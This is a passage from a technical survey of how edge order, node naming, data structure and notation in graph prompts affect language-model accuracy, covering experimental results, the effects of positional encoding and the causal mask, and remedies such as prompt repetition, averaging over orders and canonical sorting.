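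In an experiment in *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs*, Vajda (2026) varies position and order of computation separately. The model reads a set of records, one per node, each hidden in unrelated text. A record gives the node's access code and names the next node to visit and a decoy node. The question comes after all the records. It gives a starting node and asks for the code found after following a certain number of references. Each record contains the two edges that leave its node, so moving a record moves both edges.

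Vajda fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 16,000 such graphs in random order, then tested it on 200 others. For each test graph, he placed the records on the correct path next to each other, either in path order or reversed, at five places among the remaining records. With two references to follow, 128 nodes and 128 tokens of unrelated text per record, the accuracies in percent were:

| Records on the path | Start | One quarter in | Middle | Three quarters in | End |
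|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In path order | 94.0 | 88.8 | 80.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Reversed | 87.3 | 52.8 | 45.0 | 37.3 | 40.8 |

Order alone therefore changed accuracy by as much as 57 points. Reversing the path lowered accuracy by 27 points on average, and moving it from the start to the end lowered accuracy by 31 points when it was in path order. A correctly ordered path at the end, just before the question, led to lower accuracy than a reversed path at the start. It also led to lower accuracy than the original random order, which scattered the path's edges and gave 74%.

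These lists leak the answer in that, in the first cell of the table, the correct code is always in the third record. But the model trained only on random orders, so it had no chance to learn this. Leakage is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the result is good evidence that position itself can matter. It doesn't show that position caused GPT-3.5's results, because Vajda's model is small, had to answer without reasoning, and was given about 16,000 tokens, while the lists in GraphDO have a few dozen edges.

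Larger models also favour early items in some other tasks. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave fifteen models sets of items to process together, where the correct answer did not depend on the order. Accuracy was generally higher when items with the majority label came first. The available reasoning traces often mentioned only a fraction of the items, disproportionately the early ones. Telling the models to check every item did not reliably help.

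*Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compared 16 models on problems whose rules can come in any order. The more accurate models tended to have internal representations in which the different orders were easier to tell apart, so better models do not necessarily represent order less. The association was weaker on the problems that combined the most steps, and it doesn't show that separating the orders improves the answers. It is consistent with the possibility that a model keeps track of order and uses it to find what it needs.

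### How large the effect is for reasoning models

GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 are much less capable than current models, which can work through a list step by step before they answer. The best recent evidence comes from tasks that resemble graph problems.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) gave models shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", which together put up to 1,024 people in a line. Each statement is a directed edge, and the whole graph is a single path. The models had to say which of the two people at the ends was in front. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. This is weak evidence that individual answers are stable, because both orders were random and average accuracy should barely differ even if many answers flip.

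Their comparison of reasoning levels is more useful. The second version of each problem had a new order, and some of its statements also had new wording ("Bob is behind Amy"). The share of questions on which GPT-5.4 gave different answers to the two versions was:

| Reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 people | 2,048 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 39.5% |
| Low | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Medium | 1.6% | 31.5% |
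| High | 0.6% | 33.0% |

With high effort, changing the order and wording together changed the answer in fewer than one case in a hundred at the smaller sizes, and the effect of order alone was probably no larger. At 2,048 people, accuracy with high effort was 94% on the original version and 65% on the other. Jiang and Zhai note that this test also changed how the problems were presented, so length may not be the only cause. The low flip rate at low effort does not indicate success, because the model was often wrong on both versions, with accuracy of only 64.5% and 53%.

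This test has a weakness, which is that it doesn't require a search. The person at the front never stands behind anyone, so a single statement about either end is enough to answer. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, used a harder problem, in which the model reads a list of equalities between variables and must say whether two of them are equal. This is the connectivity task on a random graph. With 144 variables, the error rates of GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode peaked at about 1%. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2's error rate peaked above 90%. Zheng and colleagues did not vary the order, but a better order could lower the reasoning models' error by at most about one point, while a worse order could raise it by more.

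*seqBench* (2025), a benchmark of problems that take many steps, directly compares ordered and shuffled facts. Complete shuffling had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, whereas adding irrelevant facts clearly reduced their accuracy. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that older models did best when the rules came in the order of the proof. Together, these results suggest that the listing order needs to match the order of computation mainly when a model cannot reorganize the material itself.

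*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of finished chains of reasoning and asked models to extract the answer. On problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B fell only from 91.33% to 90.94%. This is weaker evidence about edge order than it seems, because a finished chain already contains the intermediate results, and often the answer. The experiment tests whether a model can find results in any order, whereas a model that reads an edge list still has to compute them.

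These studies suggest that edge order has an effect of about a point or less for reasoning models on problems they can work through completely, compared with up to 21 points for GPT-3.5. This is an estimate from related tasks, because none of the studies repeats the comparison of random, breadth-first and depth-first edge lists on a current model. The small model that Vajda tested is still highly sensitive to edge order.

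For models that are still sensitive, asking the same question several times does not solve the problem. In *Test-Time Symmetrization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) prove that two models can behave identically on one version of a prompt but favour different answers on average across all equivalent versions, so no number of samples from that one version can distinguish them. The theorem covers edge orders and other reversible rewritings, though their graph experiments relabel nodes. In tests on four models with up to 14 billion parameters, spreading a fixed number of attempts over several rewritings gave substantially higher accuracy than repeating the original prompt whenever a model's answer depended on how the input was written.

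## Experiments that separate edge order from node names, data structure and syntax

Two prompts can describe the same graph but differ in edge order, node names, data structure or notation. To compare the effect of edge order with the effects of the other three, researchers have to vary each one separately.

### The first systematic comparison

In *Talk Like a Graph*, Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023) compared nine ways of writing a graph for a language model. Each combines a kind of node name (numbers, letters, first names, politicians or television characters) with a way of writing an edge. They tested Google's PaLM 62B and several sizes of its successor, PaLM 2, on random graphs with 5 to 20 nodes. The six main tasks were simple, such as counting the edges or saying whether the graph contains a cycle.

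The table shows PaLM 62B's accuracy in percent on four of the tasks with five of the encodings, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| How the text describes edges | Data structure | Does an edge exist? | Count a node's neighbours | List a node's neighbours | Is there a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Edge list | 45.8 | 12.4 | 19.8 | 71.6 |
| Node 0 is connected to nodes 1, 2 | Adjacency list | 39.6 | 25.0 | 53.8 | 68.8 |
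| James and Robert are friends | Edge list | 46.6 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 82.0 |
| James and Robert are connected | Edge list | 43.2 | 16.0 | 8.2 | 81.2 |
| Barack and Jimmy are connected | Edge list | 44.6 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 81.0 |

The first two encodings use the same node names. Switching from an edge list to an adjacency list raised accuracy at listing neighbours by 34 points, probably because the whole answer is then on one line. The last two encodings differ only in node names, and their accuracies are within 1.4 points of each other on all six tasks.

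Node labels mattered much more when the prompt included worked examples of reasoning. With these examples, PaLM 62B counted a node's neighbours correctly in 71% to 75% of cases if the nodes had numbers, but in less than 18% if they had names or letters. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that numbers help when the answer is also a number. A simpler explanation for counting all the nodes is that the numbering starts at 0, so the answer is always the highest number plus one.

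Across tasks and prompt styles, the gap between the best and worst encodings ranged from 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points. Some of these gaps may reflect the model's preference for one answer. The edge in question was absent in 54% of cases, so always answering "no" would have beaten PaLM 62B under every encoding. Similarly, 82% of the graphs had a cycle, and the best score without examples was also 82%.

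These results are now mainly of historical interest, since PaLM 62B counted a graph's edges correctly at most 15% of the time without examples. They also don't measure the effect of edge order, because the edge lists shown in the paper all follow the same sorted order. A later benchmark, *GraphOmni* (2025), combines seven serialization formats with nine prompt styles.

### Dividing a serialization into three parts

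Herbst and colleagues divide a serialization into node labeling, computational structure and syntax. Computational structure consists of the data structure and the order of its entries, which includes edge order. Syntax is the notation, such as plain text or Python code.

They expect each part to affect a model differently:

- **Node labeling** doesn't change the work needed to find the answer, unless the numbers contain hints. Random relabelings should therefore have no systematic effect.
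- **Computational structure** does change the work, since a reader must search all of a shuffled edge list for a node's neighbours, or sort it first. Differences in accuracy can therefore persist even in a competent model.
- **Syntax** leaves the structure alone, but a model may have seen one notation more often in training, or the notation may need more tokens.

The experiment used 49 tasks from the Erdős benchmark, with 100 graphs per task. For each randomized test, the researchers usually drew ten relabelings or shuffles of every graph. In total, they collected more than 1.5 million answers, all at temperature 0.

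They compared three pairs of models. The first pair is Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, a general model with no special training on graphs. The second is G1, a version of Qwen2.5 that its developers fine-tuned on Erdős problems, first on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This fine-tuning raised the 7B model's average accuracy from 34% to 69%. The third is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which are larger reasoning models, also without special training on graphs.

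### Relabeling the nodes

Relabeling lowered G1's accuracy more than Qwen's, but on tasks with numerical answers, G1's outputs varied less than Qwen's from one relabeling to another. These findings are compatible because the drop in accuracy is measured against the original numbering, while the variation is measured among random numberings. If the original numbers contain a hint, every random numbering removes it, so average accuracy falls even if the answers under the random numberings all agree.

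The numbering pattern in bipartite matching is such a hint. Every edge of a bipartite graph links a node in one group to a node in the other, and the task is to pair as many linked nodes as possible without using any node twice. In Erdős, the first group always has the lowest numbers.

Herbst and colleagues attribute most of G1's greater consistency to better reasoning, since a model that finds the correct answer under every numbering gives the same answer each time. On some of the hardest tasks, though, G1's outputs varied less than Qwen's without being much more accurate, so low variation alone does not show that a model understands the graph.

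### Shuffling the edges and changing the data structure

Erdős lists edges in breadth-first order, one of the orders with which Ge and colleagues obtained better results than with random lists. Sorting the edges by node number instead made little difference on most tasks. Shuffling them completely had a much larger effect, especially on G1. The following are G1-7B's accuracies in percent on four tasks:

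| Task | Edge list, sorted | Edge list, shuffled | Adjacency list, sorted | Adjacency list, shuffled | Adjacency matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List a node's neighbours | 100.0 | 84.7 | 99.0 | 96.2 | 39.0 |
| Shortest path | 74.0 | 49.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 22.0 |
| Count connected components | 87.0 | 61.0 | 84.0 | 66.3 | 43.0 |
| Topological sort | 74.0 | 74.3 | 62.0 | 66.6 | 16.0 |

Shuffling an adjacency list did little harm on the first two tasks. Herbst and colleagues attribute this to locality, since only the edge-list shuffle separates a node's neighbours. A milder shuffle supports this explanation. When the researchers shuffled edges only within blocks that share a first node, G1-7B's accuracy fell by less than four points on each of the four tasks.

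Locality doesn't explain the whole effect of edge order. Shuffling the adjacency list kept each node's neighbours together but still lowered scores by 18 points on counting connected components, where a model has to work out which nodes can reach each other.

In bipartite matching, shuffling sorted lists reduced G1-7B's accuracy from 85% to 8% on edge lists and from 70% to 8% on adjacency lists. The nodes kept their numbers, so the hint in the numbering remained. G1 must therefore have relied on the order as well. This is plausible because a sorted adjacency list gives all entries for the first group before those for the second, so a node's position reveals its group.

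The full shuffle probably changes more than edge order. According to the paper, it randomizes everything the data structure leaves open, which for an undirected edge includes which node comes first. One printed example should list every edge in both directions, but it contains (13, 18) twice and omits (18, 13). This suggests that the program also swapped endpoints at random.

Directed graphs avoid this problem. Shuffling made almost no difference to G1-7B's accuracy on topological sorting (see the table) or on recognizing tournaments, which are directed graphs with exactly one edge between every two nodes (99% with or without shuffling). Accuracy fell from about 60% to 56% on counting strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach each other. Some of the large losses on undirected graphs may therefore come from endpoint order, although the tasks also differ in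 other ways.

Qwen-7B lost 20 points at listing neighbours when the edges were in random order, more than G1-7B did. On shortest paths, Qwen-7B scored about 30% whether or not the order was random. A weak model has less accuracy to lose, which is one reason G1 looks more sensitive on average.

Shuffling the edge list changed gpt-oss-120B's accuracy by no more than a few points on most tasks. On shortest paths, it scored about 98% with either order. But its accuracy fell from 94% to 70% on bipartite matching and from 81% to 45% on maximum flow, which asks how much can pass through a network with limited capacities. The cause is unclear. If the shuffle swapped endpoints, the model may have misread some edges as directed, but shuffling adjacency lists also lowered its maximum flow score, to 58%. The estimate of about one point for reasoning models came from simpler, related tasks, so these results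 are a reason to treat it with caution.

Matrices often led to large losses. Herbst and colleagues suggest that the length of the matrices distracts the models. But gpt-oss-120B could list a node's neighbours from a matrix 95% of the time, compared with 39% for G1-7B.

Writing each undirected edge in both directions groups all of a node's neighbours together in a sorted list, but it also doubles the number of pairs, which caused the worst errors. G1-7B's accuracy at computing a graph's density, the share of possible edges that are present, fell from 99% to 15%, as one would expect if the model counted every pair as a separate edge. An adjacency list also mentions each undirected edge twice, and G1-7B scored only 22% on density with that format. The duplication affected gpt-oss-120B much less, lowering its accuracy at counting edges from 91% to 86%.

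### Changing only the notation

To test syntax, Herbst and colleagues compared the original text with JSON, a common format for exchanging data, and with code for two Python libraries, NetworkX and PyTorch Geometric (PyG). The best format varied by model. G1-7B did best with the original text on 28 of the 49 tasks, while Qwen-7B did best with JSON on 24. gpt-oss-120B averaged 88% with every format except PyG.

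The researchers also computed the standard deviation of accuracy over the four formats for each task and averaged it over the tasks:

| Model | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B) | 5.98 | 5.86 |
| G1 (3B, 7B) | 9.69 | 10.51 |
| gpt-oss (20B, 120B) | 5.41 | 3.45 |

Most of the variation in G1's scores comes from PyG. On topological sorting, for example, G1-7B scored 79% with the original text, 73% with JSON, 79% with NetworkX and 51% with PyG. The standard deviation of these four scores is 11.5 points, or 2.8 without PyG.

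PyG differs from the other formats in more than notation. It lists the first nodes of all edges and then, in a separate row, the second nodes. In this format, the running example becomes:

[s, a, b, a], [a, b, t, c]

To find where the third edge leads, the reader must take the third entry of the second row. In a list of 30 edges, the two ends of an edge are 30 entries apart. For undirected graphs, PyG also includes each edge in both directions. Under the paper's definitions, these are changes in computational structure, so the table overstates how sensitive G1 is to syntax alone.

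### What fine-tuning teaches a model about form

Herbst and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reduces sensitivity to node labeling but increases sensitivity to computational structure and syntax, because the model specializes in the serialization it was trained on. This makes sense given what varies in the training data. Node 7 has different neighbours in every training graph, so remembering anything about the number 7 rarely helps, and the model has to use the edges. By contrast, Erdős uses the same notation and the same kind of edge order throughout, so a method that works only for that format can still score perfectly in training. Bipartite matching is consistent with this explanation, because its node numbering does follow a fixed pattern and G1 relies on it.

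If this is right, more varied training data should make a model more robust. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this for node names in *GRAIN*. They trained Qwen3 4B to convert a description of a graph into a structured list of nodes and edges and pass it to a program that computes the answer. Each training graph appeared in eight versions, which combined four kinds of names with two kinds of wording, a standard one and a realistic story. When they removed the variety of names from training, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 79.2%, and its standard deviation across naming schemes rose from about 0.7 to 5.8 percentage points (variances of 4.64 × 10⁻⁵ and 341.83 × 10⁻⁵).

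Variety alone was not enough, however. A model that learned only by imitating worked solutions to the same varied problems scored 89.1% on familiar scenarios but 73.3% on new ones, a drop of 15.8 points. Yuan and colleagues reduced the drop to 7.8 points with reinforcement learning that also rewarded the model for extracting the right graph. This reward is the number of edges that appear in both the extracted and the true graph, divided by the number that appear in either, so the order in which the model writes the edges doesn't affect it.

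The experiment varied names and wording, so it does not show that training on many edge orders would make a model insensitive to order. Vajda's small model is a counterexample, since it was fine-tuned only on random orders and its accuracy still depended on where the relevant edges appeared.

### Recognizing the same graph under other names

*Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* puts two graphs into one prompt, whereas the studies above show a model one version of a graph at a time. It asks the model whether the two graphs are isomorphic, meaning that renaming the nodes of one can turn it into the other. The researchers used 400 pairs of different graphs with 8 to 15 nodes, and 400 pairs made up of a graph with 5 to 20 nodes and a relabeled copy. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B with three formats: an edge list, an adjacency matrix and an "edge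 index", which separates first and second nodes as PyG does.

These results are for the more detailed of two prompts, which explained that node names are arbitrary. Each cell gives the percentage of pairs of different graphs that the model classified as different, followed by the percentage of relabeled copies that it classified as the same graph.

| Model | Edge list | Edge index | Adjacency matrix |
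|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 99.8 / 11.2 | 98.8 / 16.0 | 91.5 / 18.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0 / 31.5 | 98.2 / 39.2 | 100.0 / 4.5 |

Gemini answered "non-isomorphic" every time, so its perfect score on non-isomorphic pairs is no evidence that it compared the graphs. This includes the pairs that were hard to tell apart because both graphs had the same number of nodes and edges and their nodes had the same numbers of neighbours.

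With the edge index, Llama did distinguish relabeled copies from different graphs, calling 39% of the copies isomorphic but fewer than 2% of the different pairs. With a matrix, it recognized only 4.5% of the copies. The edge index gave the best result here but resembles the worst format in the tests by Herbst and colleagues, so no format is best for every model and task.

The study doesn't show that relabeling caused the failures, because it lacks a control in which both graphs are given as identical text. If a model called even identical copies non-isomorphic, it would have a preference for that answer regardless of the node names. The researchers acknowledge this gap. Relabeling can also change the order of the edges or matrix rows, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of node names. The researchers also did not test the models with step-by-step reasoning.

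### Adding labels that do not depend on the order

Another approach leaves the edge list unchanged and adds information that stays the same however the nodes are renamed or the edges reordered. *Colorful Talks with Graphs* (Zangari, Baghershahi and Medya, 2026) does this with a version of the Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm, which labels nodes by their surroundings. All nodes start with the label 1. In each round, the algorithm combines each node's label with the sorted list of its neighbours' labels, then sorts and numbers these combinations so that nodes with the same combination get the same new label.

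In the undirected version of the running example, a has three neighbours, b has two, and s, c and t have one each:

| Round | s | a | b | c | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

After the first round, each node's label reflects its number of neighbours. The second round separates t, whose only neighbour is b, from s and c, whose only neighbour is a. Further rounds change nothing, because s and c have identical positions in the graph. The labels would be the same for all 24 edge orders. Zangari and colleagues then translate the labels into colour words, with similar colours for similar labels, and add the words to the prompt.

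On graphs with 10 to 30 nodes, the gains for GPT-4o were small. Adding labels and colours to an ordinary numbered edge list raised its accuracy at detecting cycles from 89.5% to 93.0%. On shortest paths, numerical labels without colours worked best, raising accuracy from 87.8% to 91.9%. These percentages fit a test set of 123 graphs, so the difference would be five graphs. For counting triangles, the additions reduced accuracy from 16.0% to between 14.0% and 14.5%.

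The effect was larger for classifying papers in Cora, a citation network. The researchers also used this task to test whether the choice of words matters when the groups of nodes stay the same:

| Information added to the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.0 |
| Colour words | 68.9 |
| Numerical labels | 63.6 |
| Artificial names such as "Hue 3" | 15.2 |
| Human names | 6.3 |

Zangari and colleagues conclude that models make better use of the structure when familiar words express it. But the numerical labels, which have no everyday meaning, did almost as well as the colours, and this counts against their conclusion. The last two rows are also surprisingly low. Cora has seven categories, so guessing would give about 14%, and human names did worse than that. The names seem to have led the model to wrong answers rather than simply giving it no help.

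The comparison still clearly shows sensitivity to wording, since accuracy ranged from 6% to 69% for the same groups of nodes. It doesn't show that the added labels make answers more stable when the edges are reordered. The labels don't change when the edges are reordered, but the graph description in the prompt can, and its order can still affect the model's answers.

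## How token position enters the reading of an edge list, and how to remove it

A transformer needs some positional information to read an edge list, but much less than a normal language model receives. The positional encoding and the causal mask also supply each edge's place in the list, which the transformer doesn't need.

### Why some position is necessary

Without a causal mask or positional encoding, attention is a weighted sum that doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. The MLPs process each token separately, so this holds in every layer, and the model treats the tokens as an unordered collection.

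Such a model is invariant to edge order, but it cannot determine which nodes are linked. The format of Brinkmann and colleagues uses separate tokens for a node as source and as target, so the running example consists of the source tokens s, a, a, b and the target tokens a, b, c, t. The graph with edges (s, b), (b, a), (a, t), (a, c) has the same tokens. The correct first step from s is a in the running example and b in this second graph, so the model must get at least one of them wrong.

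To distinguish the two graphs, the model needs information about which source belongs with which target, but not about where the pair appears in the list. Numbering the tokens inside each edge, 0 for the first and 1 for the second, is not enough, because this only repeats the distinction between sources and targets. The model also needs something that links the two tokens of an edge, such as a rule that they can attend to each other but not to the tokens of other edges.

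### What the positional encoding and the mask add

An ordinary language model numbers all tokens in one sequence. In an edge written as a b, the model can use these positions to pair b with the token just before it, but they also give every edge a place in the list. In many newer models, which use rotary encodings, position affects attention scores only through the distance between two tokens. Moving the whole list further down the prompt doesn't change the distances within it, but reordering the edges does.

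The mask carries positional information of its own. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, consider a head whose scores depend only on distance, through some function f(i − j). With positions counted from 0, the weight that position i gives to position j is

wᵢⱼ = exp(f(i − j)) / (exp(f(0)) + … + exp(f(i)))

The denominator has i + 1 terms because the mask hides everything after i. The weights therefore depend on i itself, even though the scores don't. If f is constant, for example, every visible token gets a weight of 1/(i + 1), so i can be computed from the weight on the first token. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) cites a proof that a model can reconstruct the order of its input from the mask alone.

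Ruscio and colleagues measured how strongly absolute position affects attention in three models with rotary encodings. The effect was concentrated in the first five positions, where the mask accounted for an estimated 80% of it in Qwen 2.5 3B, 62% in Llama 3.2 3B and 49% in Mistral 7B. They attribute the rest to the token at position 0, which can attend only to itself and whose vector later tokens use. The effect fell to about a quarter of its initial size at positions 5 to 11 and then halved at positions 12 to 24, so this source of positional information should matter little for an edge list that follows a paragraph of instructions.

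### Reading the list forwards and backwards

The mask matters more for which edges a model can combine while still reading the list. The following derivation illustrates what the mask permits and does not describe what any trained model does.

In the first layer, the second token of each pair can copy the first. In the next, it can look for a matching edge earlier in the list. For the edge (a, b), leaving aside the dead end (a, c), the two directions compare as follows:

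| Order | Edge that (a, b) can use | Match it needs | What its token can then hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards: (s, a), (a, b), (b, t) | (s, a) | Own source with the other edge's target | s → a → b |
| Backwards: (b, t), (a, b), (s, a) | (b, t) | Own target with the other edge's source | a → b → t |

In the forwards case, the query must contain the edge's source and the keys must contain the targets of the earlier edges. In the backwards case, the query must contain the edge's target and the keys must contain the sources of the earlier edges. A head specialized for one match does not perform the other, so a model that combines edges inside the list needs both attention patterns to handle every order.

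Most random orders require both matches. In the list (a, b), (s, a), (b, t), the edge (a, b) comes first, so its token can use neither of the other edges. The token of (s, a) needs the backwards match to find (a, b), and the token of (b, t) needs the forwards match. For a path of k edges, the forwards match alone is enough only if the edges are listed in path order, which happens in one of the k! possible orders, or one in six for three edges.

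The mask lets a query token after the list attend to every edge, whatever the edge order. The token can therefore search backward from the goal t. It finds the edge whose target is t, say (b, t), then finds the edge whose target is b in the next layer, and continues until it reaches s. This search takes one layer per edge, so a model with few layers could benefit from doing part of it at token positions inside the list, or from spreading it over several positions that serve as register tokens, which act as working memory.

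### How often the needed edges come early enough

Work done inside the list can use only the edges that have already appeared. Suppose that a question needs k particular edges out of m and that the order is random. The chance that all k are among the first q edges is

C(q, k) / C(m, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the running example, the path has three of the four edges, and the chance that they are the first three is C(3, 3)/C(4, 3) = 1/4. These are the 6 orders out of 24 in which the dead end comes last.

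If a tree's 15 edges are listed in random order, the chance that a given three-edge path lies entirely within the first 13 is C(13, 3)/C(15, 3) = 286/455, or about 63%. In the other 37% of orders, the token of the thirteenth edge cannot attend to the complete path, even though only two edges remain. The chance that the complete path is available is 26% at the tenth edge and 80% at the fourteenth. These figures are also illustrative. They limit how often a given position *could* hold the whole path, but do not measure how often a trained model uses it that way.

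### Position bias from the causal mask

Even if two edges are both visible, they may not have equal influence. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the causal mask favours early tokens and that this bias grows with depth. An early token influences a later one both directly and through every token in between, since those tokens already contain information from it.

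A sequence of three tokens is enough to show this. Suppose that every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. The table shows the percentage of the last token's content that comes from each input token. In the right-hand column, half of each token's vector passes unchanged through the residual stream and half comes from attention.

| Layers | Attention only (token 1 / 2 / 3) | Half attention, half residual (token 1 / 2 / 3) |
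|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 17 / 17 / 67 |
| 2 | 61 / 28 / 11 | 32 / 24 / 44 |
| 3 | 79 / 18 / 4 | 45 / 25 / 30 |

Wu and colleagues prove that with attention alone, and under mild limits on the size of the weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text says. Real models don't collapse in this way. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain the difference by the residual stream. In their theory, layer t mixes the tokens according to

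(1 − λₜ) I + λₜ Aₜ

where Aₜ holds the attention weights, I leaves each token as it is, and λₜ is the share that comes from attention. If the sum of all λₜ stays finite as the number of layers grows, the later tokens keep some of their influence. If it grows without limit, the first token still takes over. A constant λ of one half belongs to the second case, so the right-hand column of the table would also collapse eventually.

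At realistic depths, the mask shifts influence towards the start of the sequence, while the residual stream and positional encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards the end. Influence is therefore often U-shaped, weakest in the middle, as in the last two rows of the right-hand column. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their predicted influence profiles with measured ones in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance between them was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without a residual stream.

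This is good evidence about the average influence of positions over many texts, but it applies only partly to edge lists. The theory leaves out the MLPs and doesn't predict which tokens a model will use for a particular question. According to the theory, the first and last edges should have an advantage over those in the middle. In Vajda's experiment, accuracy was highest with the path at the start of the list, as expected, but when the path was in the correct order, accuracy was lowest with it at the end.

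A model can attend heavily to the first token of a prompt without attending heavily to the first edge. Llama and Mistral models automatically put a special marker at the start of every prompt. When Ruscio and colleagues moved this marker to position 8, that position received over 90% of the attention from later tokens in the most affected heads. They could not recover the topic of the text from the positions that attracted the most attention. A researcher who plots attention over an edge list could therefore mistake attention to the marker for attention to early edges.

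### Repeating the list

The simplest way around the mask is to write the edge list twice. Each edge in the second copy can attend to every edge in the first, so the token of (a, b) in the second copy can attend to both (s, a) and (b, t), whatever order the list is in. *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that k copies of a text contain any k of its items in every possible order. The first item comes from the first copy, the second from the second copy, and so on. If the path is listed backwards, three copies contain (s, a), (a, b), (b, t) in path order, with other edges in between.

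One of their experiments closely resembles an edge list. The prompt describes ten chains of three numbers through statements such as "381 is positioned immediately before 512", and the model has to name the first number of the chain that contains a given last number. The chains form a graph of 20 edges, and answering requires following two of them backwards. With one copy of the statements, the accuracy of five models, including GPT-4o mini, ranged from 0% to 60%. Repeating the statements raised accuracy by 30 to 70 percentage points.

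Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results with one copy to the need to reason backwards through text that models process forwards. The mask cannot be the whole explanation, because the statements for each chain come in chain order. At the second edge's token, a model could therefore use the forwards match to find the first edge and compute the answer before the question appears. The models apparently made little use of this.

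The same researchers tested questions whose answers require combining two to four documents. Even without irrelevant documents, the best and worst orders differed by 10 to 26 points in F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. On one type of question that needs four documents, a second copy raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 35 to 65. The orders that had worked worst gained the most, which is partly expected because they had the most room to improve. With more copies, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on the number chains eventually fell again, which the researchers attribute to the repetition of irrelevant chains.

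For more general tasks, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the whole prompt, including the question. Across seven commercial and open models answering without reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the improvement came from the repeated content. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, 22 of 28 comparisons showed no significant difference, probably because models often restate the prompt when they reason.

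By contrast, *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports that repeating only the question makes no difference. This is consistent with the mask explanation, because a question that follows the text can already attend to all of it.

Repeating the edge list needs no access to the model's weights, but it makes the prompt longer. Reordering the edges can still change the answer, because each edge has a position in both copies.

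### Averaging the answers over orders

Averaging does guarantee invariance. Let f be the probability that a model gives a certain answer when it reads the edges in a certain order. Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2018), in *Janossy Pooling*, define the average over all orders π as

F(e₁, …, eₘ) = (1/m!) Σ_π f(e_π(1), …, e_π(m))

Reordering the input only changes the order of the m! terms, so the sum stays the same. The method loses no generality, because F equals f when f is already invariant. But it takes m! runs of the model, which is infeasible for a tree with 15 edges.

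Averaging over K randomly sampled edge orders takes less compute than averaging over all of them. The standard error of the estimated probability is at most 0.5/√K, or five percentage points for 100 orders. The result is no longer exactly invariant to edge order, since two sets of sampled orders can give different answers when the top answers have nearly equal average probabilities.

For models that write out their reasoning, voting among the final answers is easier than averaging probabilities. Voting makes answers more consistent, but not necessarily more correct. Suppose there are two possible answers. If a model is right under 90% of edge orders, a majority vote over five random orders is right 99% of the time. If it is right under only 40%, the vote is right just 32% of the time, and adding more orders lowers that further.

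Egressy and Stühmer tested voting over different orders of the answer options in multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a fine-tuned Gemma 2B reached 58.9% accuracy with voting over all orders, compared with an average of 55.2% for a single order. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, voting slightly lowered the accuracy of Gemma 2B without fine-tuning, from 57.5% to 56.0%.

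Murphy and colleagues describe two other ways to save computation. One is to let f see only k items at a time, which reduces the number of terms to m!/(m − k)!. With 15 edges, this gives 210 ordered pairs or 2,730 ordered triples. However, they prove that every reduction in k shrinks the set of functions the average can represent. Two edges can join two steps of a path, but longer routes need another network to combine the results. This makes the method a design for new models rather than a way to prompt existing ones.

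The other is to train the model on each example with its edges in a random order. This adds almost no computation, and both Brinkmann and colleagues and Vajda did it. It teaches f to do well on average over orders, but a single run of the trained model still gives only one term of the sum. To get an invariant answer, one would also have to average over orders when using the model.

All of this averages a model's *outputs*. Averaging over the circuits that produce them is a different operation, with different problems.

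### Choosing a canonical order

A program can also put the edges into a canonical order before the model sees them. The model then computes f(sort(e₁, …, eₘ)), which is exactly invariant to edge order because all m! lists become the same text. In alphabetical order, every version of the running example becomes

(a, b), (a, c), (b, t), (s, a)

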